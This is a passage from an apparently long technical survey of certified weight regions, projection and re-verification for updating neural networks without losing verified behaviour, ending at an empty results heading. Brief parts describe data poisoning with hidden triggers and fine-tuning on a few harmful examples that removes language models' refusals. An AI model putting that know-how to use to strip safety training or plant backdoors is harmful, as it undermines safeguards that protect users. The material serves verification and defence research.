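For example, suppose a single unit has inputs (2, 1, 2) and output 2w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃. Its current weights give 2.8, and a new task requires 4.6. With the loss ½(output − 4.6)², the gradient is −1.8 times the inputs, so a gradient step with η = 1/9 adds (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to the weights.

| Weight | Certified interval | Current value | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
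| w₁ | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| w₂ | −0.5 to 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| w₃ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The unclipped step would have solved the new task exactly. Clipping w₃ keeps the weights in the region but reduces the output to 4.0.

Clipping returns a network in the box whatever weights it is given, so the guarantee holds for any training data, and even if the training code has a bug. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that a rule does not have to find the nearest point, as long as its result lies in the region. Going back to the old weights whenever the new ones fall outside the region would be just as safe, but it would discard the whole update.

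Clipping has to be the last change to the weights, because later rounding can move a weight outside its interval. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for instance, stores 1.1 as 1.1015625, which is outside the interval for w₃. A user who stores weights in this format should move the ends of each interval inwards, before clipping, to numbers that the format can represent.

### After every step or once at the end

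Projecting once, after training, requires only the final weights, so it works even if someone else did the training with unknown software. But clipping changes the weights that left their intervals after the other weights have already adjusted to them. In the example, this leaves the unit with an error of 0.6. In a deep network, the clipped model may do worse on the new task than the model did before training.

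Projected gradient descent projects the weights back into the region after every step, which lets the other weights compensate for any that are clipped. In the example, the second step adds (0.133, 0.067, 0.133). Clipping cancels the change to w₃, but the other two changes raise the output to 4.33. Each further step reduces the error to 4/9 of its previous value, and the weights approach (1.14, 0.12, 1.1), which gives exactly 4.6. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues train this way in their continual-learning experiments. The certificate also covers every intermediate network, which matters if a model stays in use while it learns.

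If the search saved several boxes, the user can project onto the nearest one or the one that gives the lowest loss, and these rules can select different boxes. In the earlier two-weight example, where w₁w₂ must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, one of the largest safe boxes, box A, has w₁ from 0.577 to 1 and w₂ from 0.866 to 1.5. Box B has the two intervals swapped. If training proposes (1.4, 1.3), projection gives (1, 1.3) in box A, at a distance of 0.4, and (1.4, 1) in box B, at a distance of 0.3. The nearest-box rule selects B, but the lowest-loss rule may select A if the new task needs a large w₂. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used the lowest-loss rule, which requires one extra forward pass per box, for photographs and for classifiers built on language models.

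All the weights must lie in the same box. Taking the interval for w₁ from B and the interval for w₂ from A would allow (1.5, 1.5), where the output is 2.25.

### A sequence of tasks

Suppose the model learns a first task and the user computes a box T₁ for it. Training on the second task stays inside T₁ and ends at a network θ₂. The user then computes a box T₂ around θ₂ for the second task. From then on, updates must stay in the intersection of T₁ and T₂, where every network meets both specifications. Boxes are easy to intersect, though intersecting more general regions can be NP-hard.

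The intersection is never empty because it always contains the current network. Training on task k keeps θₖ inside all the earlier boxes, and the search builds Tₖ around θₖ. The pseudocode of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues includes an exit for an empty box, but a correct run never reaches it. The search can build Tₖ only if θₖ meets the specification for task k. If training inside the earlier boxes cannot produce such a θₖ, the user has to relax the new threshold or leave the new task uncertified.

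The intersection never becomes empty, but it can become too small to be useful. In the three-weight example, training left w₃ at 1.1, the upper end of its interval. If the box for the new task allows 1.05 to 1.25, the intersection is only 1.05 to 1.1, a quarter of the original width. If the new interval starts at 1.1, w₃ can never move again. Intersecting never widens an interval, and if each task halved the widths, about a thousandth of the original widths would remain after ten tasks.

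*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* warns that an attacker could also exploit this shrinking, using a malicious dataset to end all further learning. For example, a task that the network passes with almost no margin may have a tiny box, and certifying that task would permanently freeze most of the weights. The guarantees for earlier tasks would still hold.

Those guarantees never weaken as the boxes shrink. If T_j lies inside an earlier box Tₖ, and Lₖ is the loss on task k, then

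max over θ in T_j of Lₖ(θ) ≤ max over θ in Tₖ of Lₖ(θ)

because the left side is a maximum over fewer networks. In the two-weight example, the output can differ from 1 by up to 0.44 when both weights lie between 0.8 and 1.2, but only by up to 0.21 when they lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Theorem 3.2 in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* prints this inequality the wrong way round. Its proof relies on one box lying inside the other, which gives the direction shown here, so the method itself is unaffected.

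### Recomputing the region from stored data

With replay, a new region computed from stored data can replace the shrinking intersection. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a single box around the current network in which the average score on each stored task i is at most a threshold δᵢ. With the same data and bounds, the best such box is at least as large as the intersection, because the intersection already meets every threshold.

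The new box can also extend beyond the old ones. In the two-weight example, the network (2, 0.5) is safe but lies outside the box from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose each new box lets both weights vary by 20% around the current network. If the current weights multiply to 1, the outputs in the box range from 0.64 to 1.44, so the box is safe. Training can move to (1.2, 0.83) in the first box, to (1.44, 0.69) in the second and to (1.73, 0.58) in the third. The fourth box contains (2, 0.5). A chain of small boxes can follow the curved safe set much further than any single box.

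Each new region needs its own certificate, with a margin for sampling error, before training continues. Replay therefore loses part of the original advantage, which was that the old data were no longer needed once the proof was finished.

### Checking each update with the help of old proofs

Two other approaches offer similar assurance without moving the weights into a region computed in advance.

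| Approach | When the proof happens | What it needs to know about the update | What happens to an unsafe update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified region | before the update | nothing | projection moves it into the region |
| Re-verification | after each update | the new weights | the user rejects or repairs it |
| Reachable weights | alongside training | the algorithm, and the data up to limited tampering | the check fails, and the user rejects it |

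Re-verification takes less computation if the verifier can reuse parts of the previous proof. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) starts from a network for which a verifier has proved that every input in a given set leads to a safe output. The proof supplies sets S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, where Sᵢ contains every value layer i can produce from those inputs. After fine-tuning, the verifier checks whether the new weights still send every point of each Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁, with matching checks at the input and output. If all the checks pass, the old proof also covers the new network. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel.

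They tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car that steers by camera. They verified only the layers after the convolutions and fine-tuned the network four times in succession. Re-verification took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original verification time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The paper's headline figure of 0.16% is for a larger set of inputs with unchanged weights. If the first layer's check fails, the verifier may have to start from scratch.

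These layer checks also define a certified region, although Cheng and Yan do not describe them that way. Suppose the stored sets give an interval for each unit's value before its ReLU. A unit with weights w and bias b passes if w · z + b stays in its interval at every corner z of the box of incoming values. Each corner gives two linear conditions on w and b, so the weights and biases that pass form a convex region around the original network. One weight of a unit can move further if another compensates, so this region is not a box.

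In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) use stored intervals of this kind to repair updates. During retraining, they add a few synthetic examples from the inputs each property covers, along with a penalty for leaving the intervals. If a property's stored proof then fails, they try to verify the property from scratch, and if that also fails, they adjust biases. For a unit with the interval [l, u], the new bias must lie between l − min(w · z) and u − max(w · z), and they choose the midpoint. For example, if the interval is [1, 3] and w · z ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, the bias can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and they set it to 1. If w · z ranges from 0 to 3, no bias works, and the method has to widen the stored interval or drop the property.

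Only one of their 45 models, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, needed this repair. No bias worked for any of its five outputs until they widened two of the intervals. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%. The method preserved every property in their tests, but this was not guaranteed in advance, because a repair can fail.

The layer checks can reject a safe network, because the stored sets may be larger than necessary. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, speed up complete verifiers, which never return "unknown". When such a verifier cannot settle a problem, it splits the problem into cases according to whether a given ReLU is active, and splits those further if necessary. Their tool records which splits helped for the old network and starts from them for the new one. In a small worked example, this reduced the bounding calculations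 from nine to three. Verification was on average 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for collision-avoidance networks, so each update still required a substantial part of a full verification.

Reusing proofs does not always save time. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) tested six networks on each of two image datasets, reusing proofs between different sets of inputs to the same network. The share of reusable proofs varied widely across networks and training methods, and reuse sometimes slowed verification down. A wider stored set covers more cases, but it leaves the sign of more ReLU inputs undecided, which can make the bounds too loose to prove anything. The study did not cover changes to the weights, but stored sets for updated networks face the same trade-off.

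### Enclosing every network that training could produce

The third approach leaves training unrestricted and computes where it could end. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, consider an attacker who may tamper with up to n examples in each batch, by a limited amount or, in another version, arbitrarily. Their algorithm keeps a box that contains all the weights the attacker could have caused so far. At each step, it bounds the average gradient over every network in the box and every permitted change to the batch. It then updates the ends of the box:

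θ_L ← θ_L − ηΔ_U and θ_U ← θ_U − ηΔ_L

where Δ_L and Δ_U are the lower and upper bounds on the gradient. After training, the usual bounds on a network's output over a box limit the damage that any such attack could do.

An example with one weight shows how the box grows. Let the loss be ½(w − y)², and start at w = 0 with η = 0.5. A batch has ten labels, all equal to 1, and the attacker may change one of them by up to 0.5. The average label is then between 0.95 and 1.05, and after one step w is between 0.475 and 0.525. After two steps, the algorithm gives a range of 0.6875 to 0.8125, but the true range is 0.7125 to 0.7875. The algorithm overestimates the range because it combines the lowest weight with the highest gradient, which occurs only at the highest weight. After ten steps with similar batches, the computed range is about 5.7 wide, while the true range is still less than 0.1 wide.

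For this reason, useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. Fine-tuning only the last layers also helps. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the dense layer of a retinal-scan classifier to recognise drusen, the rarest condition in the dataset. Each batch had 6,000 images, half of which showed drusen. When the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could change about 600 labels per batch, a fifth of the drusen images.

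Two later papers extend this method. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) applies it to removing people's data from a model and to privacy guarantees, and tightens the bounds using mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers). *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the tampering, the training and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack exactly, but the paper demonstrates this only on small models.

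If the box of reachable weights lies inside a certified region, no projection is needed. Projection preserves the old specification whatever data the model is trained on, but an attacker can still teach the model a wrong answer or a hidden trigger on the new task without leaving the region. A bound on the reachable weights can also limit that damage, provided the attacker stays within the assumed limits.

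### Behaviour outside the specification

These methods protect only the behaviour that someone has specified. Pham and Sun trained a network on the digits 0 and 1 and proved 25 properties, each being that small changes to a particular image would not alter its label. They then retrained the network four times, adding two new digits each time. All 25 properties still held, but the final network's accuracy over all ten digits was 34.2%. It misclassified every test image of the digits 2 to 7, which no property covered and whose training images were no longer available. It recognised 64.4% of zeros, 78.1% of ones and over 95% of eights and nines. With a fifth of the old training data, the same method kept all 25 properties and reached 89.5% accuracy.

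A limit on average error can allow similar losses. If the limit is 5%, a network can miss every case of a disease that 4% of patients have, unless someone sets a separate limit on those misses before the update.

The guarantee also depends on whoever updates the network, because anyone who holds the weights can train without projection and may leave the box, where the certificate doesn't apply. Checking whether a network lies in the box takes only two comparisons per weight and no data, but the checker needs access to the weights actually in use.

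### Medical devices and fine-tuning agreements

The US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts issued the medical-device guidelines that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite in 2023. They cover predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes changes to a device before making them. A certified region could form part of the evidence for such a plan. The manufacturer controls the training and has a strong incentive to apply the projection, and an auditor could check whether each released version lies inside the box.

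The certificate would show only that the error rate on the original population stays below its limit. An update may be meant to improve the device or make it work with a new scanner, and the manufacturer would still have to test each version on the new data to show that it does. The certificate would only remove the need to repeat the old tests.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also propose using certified regions in terms of use, so that a developer could allow customers to fine-tune a language model on condition that the weights stay in a published region. This would give the contract a precise test for a breach, but it would not stop a customer who downloads the weights and wants to remove the safety training. The condition is much easier to enforce if the developer runs the fine-tuning on its own computers, clips the weights to the region and gives customers access only to the finished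 model. Even then, someone must first certify a useful region for the model's refusals. In their language-model experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify only a small classifier that takes a frozen model's output as input, so their guarantees do not cover the answers a language model writes.

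## Experiments on image and text classifiers

A certified box is useful only if a network can still learn inside it. The experiments therefore measure how accurate a network becomes on new tasks while its weights stay in the box, and how far the certified accuracy on old tasks is below the network's actual accuracy on them.

### Three test protocols

Most of the image experiments split ten classes into five tasks of two classes each, which the network learns in turn. Split-MNIST does this with handwritten digits and Split-CIFAR-10 with small colour photographs. Three protocols differ in what the network has to answer:

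- In task-incremental learning, the tester says which task each image comes from, so the network only has to choose between two classes.
- In domain-incremental learning, every task asks the same question, such as whether a digit is odd or even, and the tester does not name the task.
- In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all the classes seen so far, again without knowing the task.

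Guessing gives 50% accuracy in the first two protocols and 10% in the third once the network has seen all ten classes.

### InterContiNet

The 2022 experiments with InterContiNet, which shrinks a wide box, were the first to measure this trade-off. The table shows some of the results from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. Each figure is the average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises the network when its outputs on the new images drift from those of the old network. The last column is for a network trained on all the classes together.

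| Dataset and protocol | InterContiNet | LwF | EWC | Plain gradient descent | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST, task | 98.93 | 97.03 | 97.01 | 96.27 | 99.74 |
| Split-MNIST, domain | 77.77 | 82.76 | 76.90 | 64.58 | 99.03 |
| Split-MNIST, class | 40.73 | 49.37 | 18.90 | 19.01 | 98.49 |
| Split-CIFAR-10, task | 72.64 | 93.03 | 67.33 | 64.74 | 93.11 |
| Split-CIFAR-10, domain | 69.48 | 76.97 | 70.26 | 69.22 | 90.54 |
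| Split-CIFAR-10, class | 19.07 | 13.89 | 11.83 | 15.56 | 82.72 |

InterContiNet did best on digits in the task-incremental protocol, where the network is given the task. Each task has its own output layer, which later training doesn't change, so the box has to restrict only the shared layers. In the class-incremental protocol, EWC and plain gradient descent scored about 19%, roughly the accuracy of a network that classifies only the last two digits correctly. InterContiNet did much better, but worse than LwF. On photographs, LwF was far ahead in the task-incremental protocol, and InterContiNet did no better in the domain-incremental protocol than training without any protection against forgetting.

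InterContiNet guarantees a chosen fraction of the accuracy it reaches on each task, such as 95% of 95.3% in the earlier example. For digits, the fraction was 90% in the task-incremental protocol and 80% in the other two. For Split-CIFAR-10 it was 10%, so no guarantee could exceed 10% accuracy. The Split-CIFAR-10 guarantees are worthless in practice, because a classifier that gives the same answer to every image gets half of a balanced two-class task right.

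The fraction also helps to explain the low class-incremental score on digits. Each task had to keep at least 80% of the accuracy it had just after training. If this also held on the test images, a final average of 40.73% means the tasks averaged at most 51% just after training. Forgetting therefore lowered the average by at most about 10 percentage points. Most of the gap to 98.49% arose because the network never learned the later tasks well.

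Measured accuracy can be far above the guaranteed accuracy. In one run on clothing images with the fraction set to 5%, the guaranteed accuracy on the first task was below 5%, but the network's measured accuracy on that task stayed above 90% through all the later tasks. The proof did not rule out a collapse in accuracy, but the later tasks did not cause one.

Krukowski and colleagues report that HINT, the successor that produces boxes with a second network, reached 79.2% accuracy against InterContiNet's 42.0%. The test used twenty tasks of five classes each, with the task known. But they added batch normalisation, which InterContiNet had to leave out, and HINT's guarantee is not strict. Their class-incremental accuracy on Split-CIFAR-10 is 24.2% in one table and 72.9% in another. The higher figure may be mislabelled, since it is close to their domain-incremental result of 74.0%.

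### Boxes grown around the current network

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on Split-MNIST with a small network of two convolutional layers, each with eight channels, and one fully connected layer. With ordinary padding, the network has at most about 65,000 weights and biases, all of which may vary within the box. They ran the experiment 100 times, each time with newly drawn pairs of one odd and one even digit. They report most of their results only as graphs.

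When the task was known, every method learned the new digits and kept the old ones. In the two harder protocols, domain-incremental and class-incremental, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The certified method was competitive with the uncertified ones in both, and in the domain-incremental protocol it kept more of its accuracy on the first task. This is expected, because every later box must lie inside the first one. The same constraint leaves less room to learn later tasks, and in the class-incremental protocol that room was small unless a sample of the next task guided the search.

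The same graphs show the collapse of InterContiNet's box mentioned earlier, but the settings listed for that comparison are odd. On digits, InterContiNet's batch size is listed as one million, which is more than the whole dataset, and it trains for as few as five passes through the data. This may be a misprint. If it is not, InterContiNet got as few as five training steps, and the comparison is unfair to this older method.

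Storing examples from earlier tasks greatly improved accuracy in the class-incremental protocol. The team tried stores of 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 images, which the algorithm could use to compute new boxes. With the largest store, the method did better than A-GEM, an uncertified method that uses stored examples to correct each training step. The store brought no such gain in the task-incremental protocol, because accuracy was already high without it.

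For Split-CIFAR-10, the team trained a ResNet18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, on the first task and then froze most of it. According to the main text, only the final linear layer changed afterwards, but the appendix describes a small multi-layer classifier on top of the frozen network. If the main text is right and the layer has ten outputs, fewer than one weight in 2,000 could change. The main text also describes five random tasks, while the appendix lists four chosen pairs, such as cat and truck. In the domain-incremental experiment, the network had to decide whether a photograph showed an animal. Only four CIFAR-10 classes are not animals, so there could be at most four tasks if each had one class of each kind.

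In the domain-incremental protocol, the certified method was consistently more accurate than the uncertified ones, but the accuracy it guaranteed was lower than what they achieved. In the class-incremental protocol, all the methods did badly on average, although the certified one preserved performance on the first task much better.

### Certified and measured accuracy

How useful a certificate is depends on whether every update can be tested on the old task. Suppose that, after an update, measured accuracy on an old task is 80% with EWC and 85% with a certified method that guarantees 70%. Someone who can test every update should compare the two measured accuracies and can ignore the guarantee. Someone who no longer has the old data needs the guarantee, because it covers every update that stays in the box, while EWC's 80% was measured on one past run and may not hold for the next.

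The 15-point gap in this example could have two causes. Some network in the box may really have only 70% accuracy, even though ordinary training did not find it, or the bounds may be loose and the worst network much better than 70%. Searching the box for the network that does worst on the old data, by reversing the gradient steps used in training, could narrow this down. If the search found a network with 74% accuracy, at least 11 of the 15 points would reflect a real danger, and tighter bounds could recover at most 4. No such search is reported for the 2022 or 2025 experiments, so it is unclear how much tighter bounds would help.

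### Text classifiers on frozen embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A linear layer can classify the texts from these numbers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested certified updates on hate-speech detection with this setup. They took embeddings from five frozen models, some commercial and some open, including ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba.

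For each embedding model, the researchers trained a linear layer on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They then computed boxes of weights within which every version of the layer was guaranteed a minimum balanced accuracy on Jigsaw. Next, they trained the layer on each of five other datasets, keeping its weights inside a box. These datasets included tweets, comments from news sites, messages that use emoji to express abuse, and HateCheck, a set of test cases written to expose the weaknesses of hate-speech detectors.

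Keeping the weights in the box sometimes lowered accuracy on the new dataset slightly, and sometimes matched or beat the comparison method, EWC. The certificates were well above trivial levels and often guaranteed that the classifier would keep a substantial part of its accuracy on Jigsaw. EWC was run only on embeddings from one open model, M2-BERT, so a certified classifier built on a stronger embedding model could beat it even if the update method were no better. Only the certified results for M2-BERT allow a like-for-like comparison.

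In a second experiment, the team classified texts as negative, neutral or positive. They trained the linear layer on English and then updated it on other languages from an eight-language dataset. With embeddings from Voyage-3, OpenAI and Google, the certified updates did about as well as EWC on Voyage-3, and occasionally better, again with non-trivial guarantees for English.

These experiments certify only a linear layer, so they do not show that a language model's own weights can be certified. OpenAI's embedding model produces 3,072 numbers per text by default, so a layer with two outputs has 6,146 weights and biases. A single linear layer is also unusually easy to certify, because its interval bound is exact for each example. The team says the method can accommodate foundation models of any size, which is true in that the proof treats the embeddings as fixed inputs. If the supplier changes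 the embedding model, the certificate no longer applies.

### Moving more of the network

InterContiNet's digit classifier, with 478,410 weights and biases, is the largest network in these experiments in which every weight could change under a useful guarantee. Star sets have covered about 103 million weights in one layer of a photograph classifier, but only for tiny changes, and nobody used that region for further training.

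Language models are often fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which avoids changing all the weights separately. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a product BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this reduces the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to 65,536. A certified box around W would cover such an update as long as every entry of W + BA stayed in its interval. Clipping an entry that left its interval would usually destroy the update's low-rank form, though the merged matrix would still be safe. No box of useful size is yet available for the inner layers of a language model, because interval bounds loosen with depth and width.

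*PLATE* (2026) studies forgetting in adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network. In its theory, an update causes no forgetting if it doesn't change the network's behavior on any of the old task's inputs, but checking this requires the old data. Methods without that data can only keep updates approximately at right angles to the directions that matter for the old task. The paper derives a lower bound on the worst-case forgetting that this approximation allows, whereas a certificate would need an upper bound.

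### Sampled measurements in language models

Researchers have measured how far the weights of whole language models can move before safety fails, but they did so by sampling. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, along random directions. They scaled each direction so that a step of 1 changed every layer by the length of its weight vector. At 20 points between −0.5 and 0.5, they gave each model 80 harmful prompts and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase.

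All four models stayed about as safe as before over some distance in weight space, then abruptly became unsafe. The team calls the safe region a safety basin. Their VISAGE score averages the safety margin, 100 minus the percentage of harmful prompts that succeed, over the sampled points, usually along three directions. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 failed on 85.2% of 520 prompts and Vicuna on 89.2%. The higher-scoring model failed slightly less often, but this compares only two models, and both failed on most prompts.

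The basin also depends on the instructions placed before the user's message. When Peng and colleagues removed these instructions from one version of Mistral, its score fell from 74.1 to 20.8, even though the weights they sampled around were unchanged. A specification for a language model would therefore also have to include the instructions.

Later papers also take measurements along random directions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines the basin as the connected set of safe weights around the aligned model, which is the component of the safe set in which a certified region must lie. It estimates the basin's size from 100 random directions. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares repair methods by their VISAGE scores, which are measured along random directions.

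Random directions are a poor guide to what training will do. In a space of 7 billion dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 0.00001 along any particular direction. A model can therefore tolerate very long random steps even if a tiny step in one harmful direction would break it. *AsFT* (2025) similarly objects that earlier work treated all directions alike. It found that weights can move a long way along the direction that safety training took, and that harmful updates lie mostly at right angles to it.

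Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested both random and worst-case directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, they added independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight and concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions left its safety score unchanged. Forty-four random draws can support this conclusion if all are safe, because 44 safe draws in a row would occur less than 1% of the time if only 90% of directions were safe. But when they used gradient steps to look for the worst direction, even the smallest movement they tried destroyed the model's abilities.

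Real fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Moving towards a version of Qwen that its developers had fine-tuned on similar data had much the same effect as moving in a random direction. Moving towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, reduced safety sooner, and ten training steps on harmful examples removed it very quickly. Chen and colleagues nevertheless propose random noise as an empirical upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning. They do not count fine-tuning on Alpaca as benign; if it is counted, the Alpaca result conflicts with their proposal. An earlier finding by Nikkumbh and colleagues also conflicts with it, because fine-tuning on harmless instructions increased unsafe answers in Korean while random updates of the same size had no detectable effect. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that even undirected changes, such as quantisation or hardware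 faults, may be enough to weaken safety.

The same team also proves a bound that covers every direction, including the worst. It applies to a model that adds fresh random noise to all its weights before it answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the original noisy model has an average safety score of p, then after an update of length r the average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The worst possible arrangement puts all the unsafe weights on the far side of a flat boundary that the update approaches head-on. With p = 0.9, that boundary is 1.28σ away from the original weights. An update of length σ leaves it only 0.28σ away, and the score can fall to 61%.

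For Qwen2.5-7B, the team established p of at least 0.9 on a set of harmful prompts with σ = 0.003. The guarantee falls to 50% for a weight update of total length 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about 250 because it moves all 7 billion weights. In bfloat16, a weight near 0.01 changes in steps of about 0.00006, so an update of length 0.0038 could move only about 4,000 such weights by one step each. The radius grows in proportion to σ. The team showed on a model of 127 million parameters that training with noise makes a network tolerate more noise, but a σ of 0.01 with the same p would extend the radius only to about 0.013.

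## Certified regions for policies that act over many steps

A policy is a network that chooses actions for a robot or a game-playing agent. Each action affects the state the policy must respond to next, so changing the policy's weights changes the data on which its specification is judged. The images and texts in the earlier experiments, by contrast, stay the same whatever a network answers.

### Data that depend on the weights

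A classifier's specification limits an average over a fixed distribution of examples. For a policy, the corresponding requirement is

E[φ(θ, s)] ≤ δ, with s drawn from d_θ

where φ(θ, s) is 1 if the policy acts unsafely in state s and 0 otherwise, and d_θ is the distribution of states that the policy with weights θ visits. The weights now appear twice. Suppose a delivery robot always took the left corridor while its owner recorded 10,000 states. Every policy in a box might be safe in all of them, but an update inside the box could send the robot down the right corridor, where nobody has checked anything. The margins for sampling error no longer apply either, because they assume independent examples from one fixed distribution. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes the same difficulty for policies that imitate an expert.

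One remedy is to limit how much the policy can change. If no action becomes more than α times as likely as under a safe base policy, no episode of T steps becomes more than α^T times as likely. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses the largest ratio of new to base action probabilities to bound the probability that the new policy violates a safety property. Such bounds weaken quickly as episodes get longer. With α = 1.1 and a base policy that fails in 0.1% of episodes, the α^T bound on the failure rate is 11.7% for 50 steps and exceeds 100% for 100 steps, where it is no longer useful.

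### A safe action in every critical state

SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, uses a rule about actions instead of the distribution of states. The rule labels an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. An engineer can often write such a rule without knowing how the rest of the environment behaves, for example "next to a hole, moving towards the hole is unsafe". A state is safety-critical if at least one action in it is unsafe. SafeAdapt lists all the critical states and looks for a box of weights in which every policy chooses a safe action in every one of these states. A policy can only enter an unsafe state by taking an unsafe action in a critical state, so a policy that never does this stays safe wherever it starts and whatever route it follows.

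Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a standard test environment, shows what such a list contains. An agent moves left, right, up or down across a grid and must reach the goal without entering a hole. This is the standard small map:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | ice | ice | ice |
| Row 2 | ice | hole | ice | hole |
| Row 3 | ice | ice | ice | hole |
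| Row 4 | hole | ice | ice | goal |

The agent can move from eleven cells, and eight of them border a hole, so the list has eight entries. Three moves are safe in seven of these cells, but only two are safe in row 2, column 3, which has a hole on either side.

### The k/(k+1) threshold

A policy gives every action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in a classifier. At deployment, the agent takes the most likely action. The search for a box needs a smooth substitute for whether that action is safe, just as it does for accuracy, and uses the total probability of the safe actions.

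Suppose k actions are safe and their total probability is more than k/(k+1). Their average probability is then more than 1/(k+1), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k+1). The unsafe actions have a total probability of less than 1/(k+1), so the most likely action is safe. With three safe actions, their total probability must be more than 75% for this argument to apply.

No lower threshold would work for every policy. If three safe actions have a probability of 0.24 each and the unsafe one has 0.28, the safe total is 0.72 but the agent takes the unsafe action. But a total below the threshold doesn't prove the policy is unsafe. Safe probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05 total only 0.6, yet the most likely action is safe. With three safe actions and one unsafe action, only a total below 0.5 guarantees an unsafe choice.

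Between these limits, raising the total can make a policy worse. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with two safe actions and one unsafe action. Safe probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 leave 0.40 for the unsafe action, so the agent acts safely. Changing them to 0.38 and 0.23 raises the safe total from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action, now at 0.39, becomes the most likely. The search must therefore keep the total above the threshold rather than merely increase it.

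Interval bounds give the lowest possible safe total over a whole box, just as they gave the lowest probability of the correct class. The alternating search described earlier then grows the box, requiring this lowest total to exceed M/(M+1) in every critical state, where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state.

A confident policy meets the threshold more easily. Dividing all of a policy's scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, makes it more confident without changing its choices. If the safe actions score 2, 0 and 0 and the unsafe one scores 1.5, the safe actions have a total probability of 0.68 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at a temperature of 0.25. Anisimov and colleagues adjust the temperature until the starting policy meets the threshold.

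A final check of the box can omit the threshold. The box passes if, in each critical state, at least one safe action's lowest score is higher than every unsafe action's highest score. The box for the standard Frozen Lake map passes.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, so that the list of critical states can be complete. A complete list is realistic for a small grid but not for camera images, since even images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels allow about 10^1888 inputs.

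The starting policy must meet the threshold in every critical state, including states it never visits. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, so the policy gets little practice in such states. Anisimov and colleagues therefore add a training stage that teaches the policy the listed safe actions directly.

The theorem also assumes that the agent always takes the most likely action. If it sampled actions according to their probabilities, a policy just above the 75% threshold could act unsafely almost a quarter of the time in each critical state, and its chance of at least one unsafe action in ten such states could be about 94%. Training algorithms usually sample actions to explore, so the guarantee covers the policies that training produces but not the exploration during training. It also does not cover hazards that exist only in the new task.

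Every critical state must also have at least one safe action. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* why a state may have none. A car that has not yet hit an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop, so the mistake was made several steps earlier. One can mark such states as unsafe, look for other states that now have no safe action, and repeat. This is easy in a small finite environment, but for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can always determine which states make an accident unavoidable.

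The calculation can also leave very few safe cells. Frozen Lake has a slippery setting in which a move may carry the agent at right angles to its chosen direction. Every action in row 2, column 3 might then end in a hole, so that cell counts as unsafe. This leaves the cell below it with no safe action either, and repeating this reasoning eliminates every cell outside the top row. An agent there can stay safe only by always choosing "up", so it never reaches the goal. SafeAdapt's policies did reach the goal in the experiments, so the team presumably turned slipping off.

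### Results in two grid worlds

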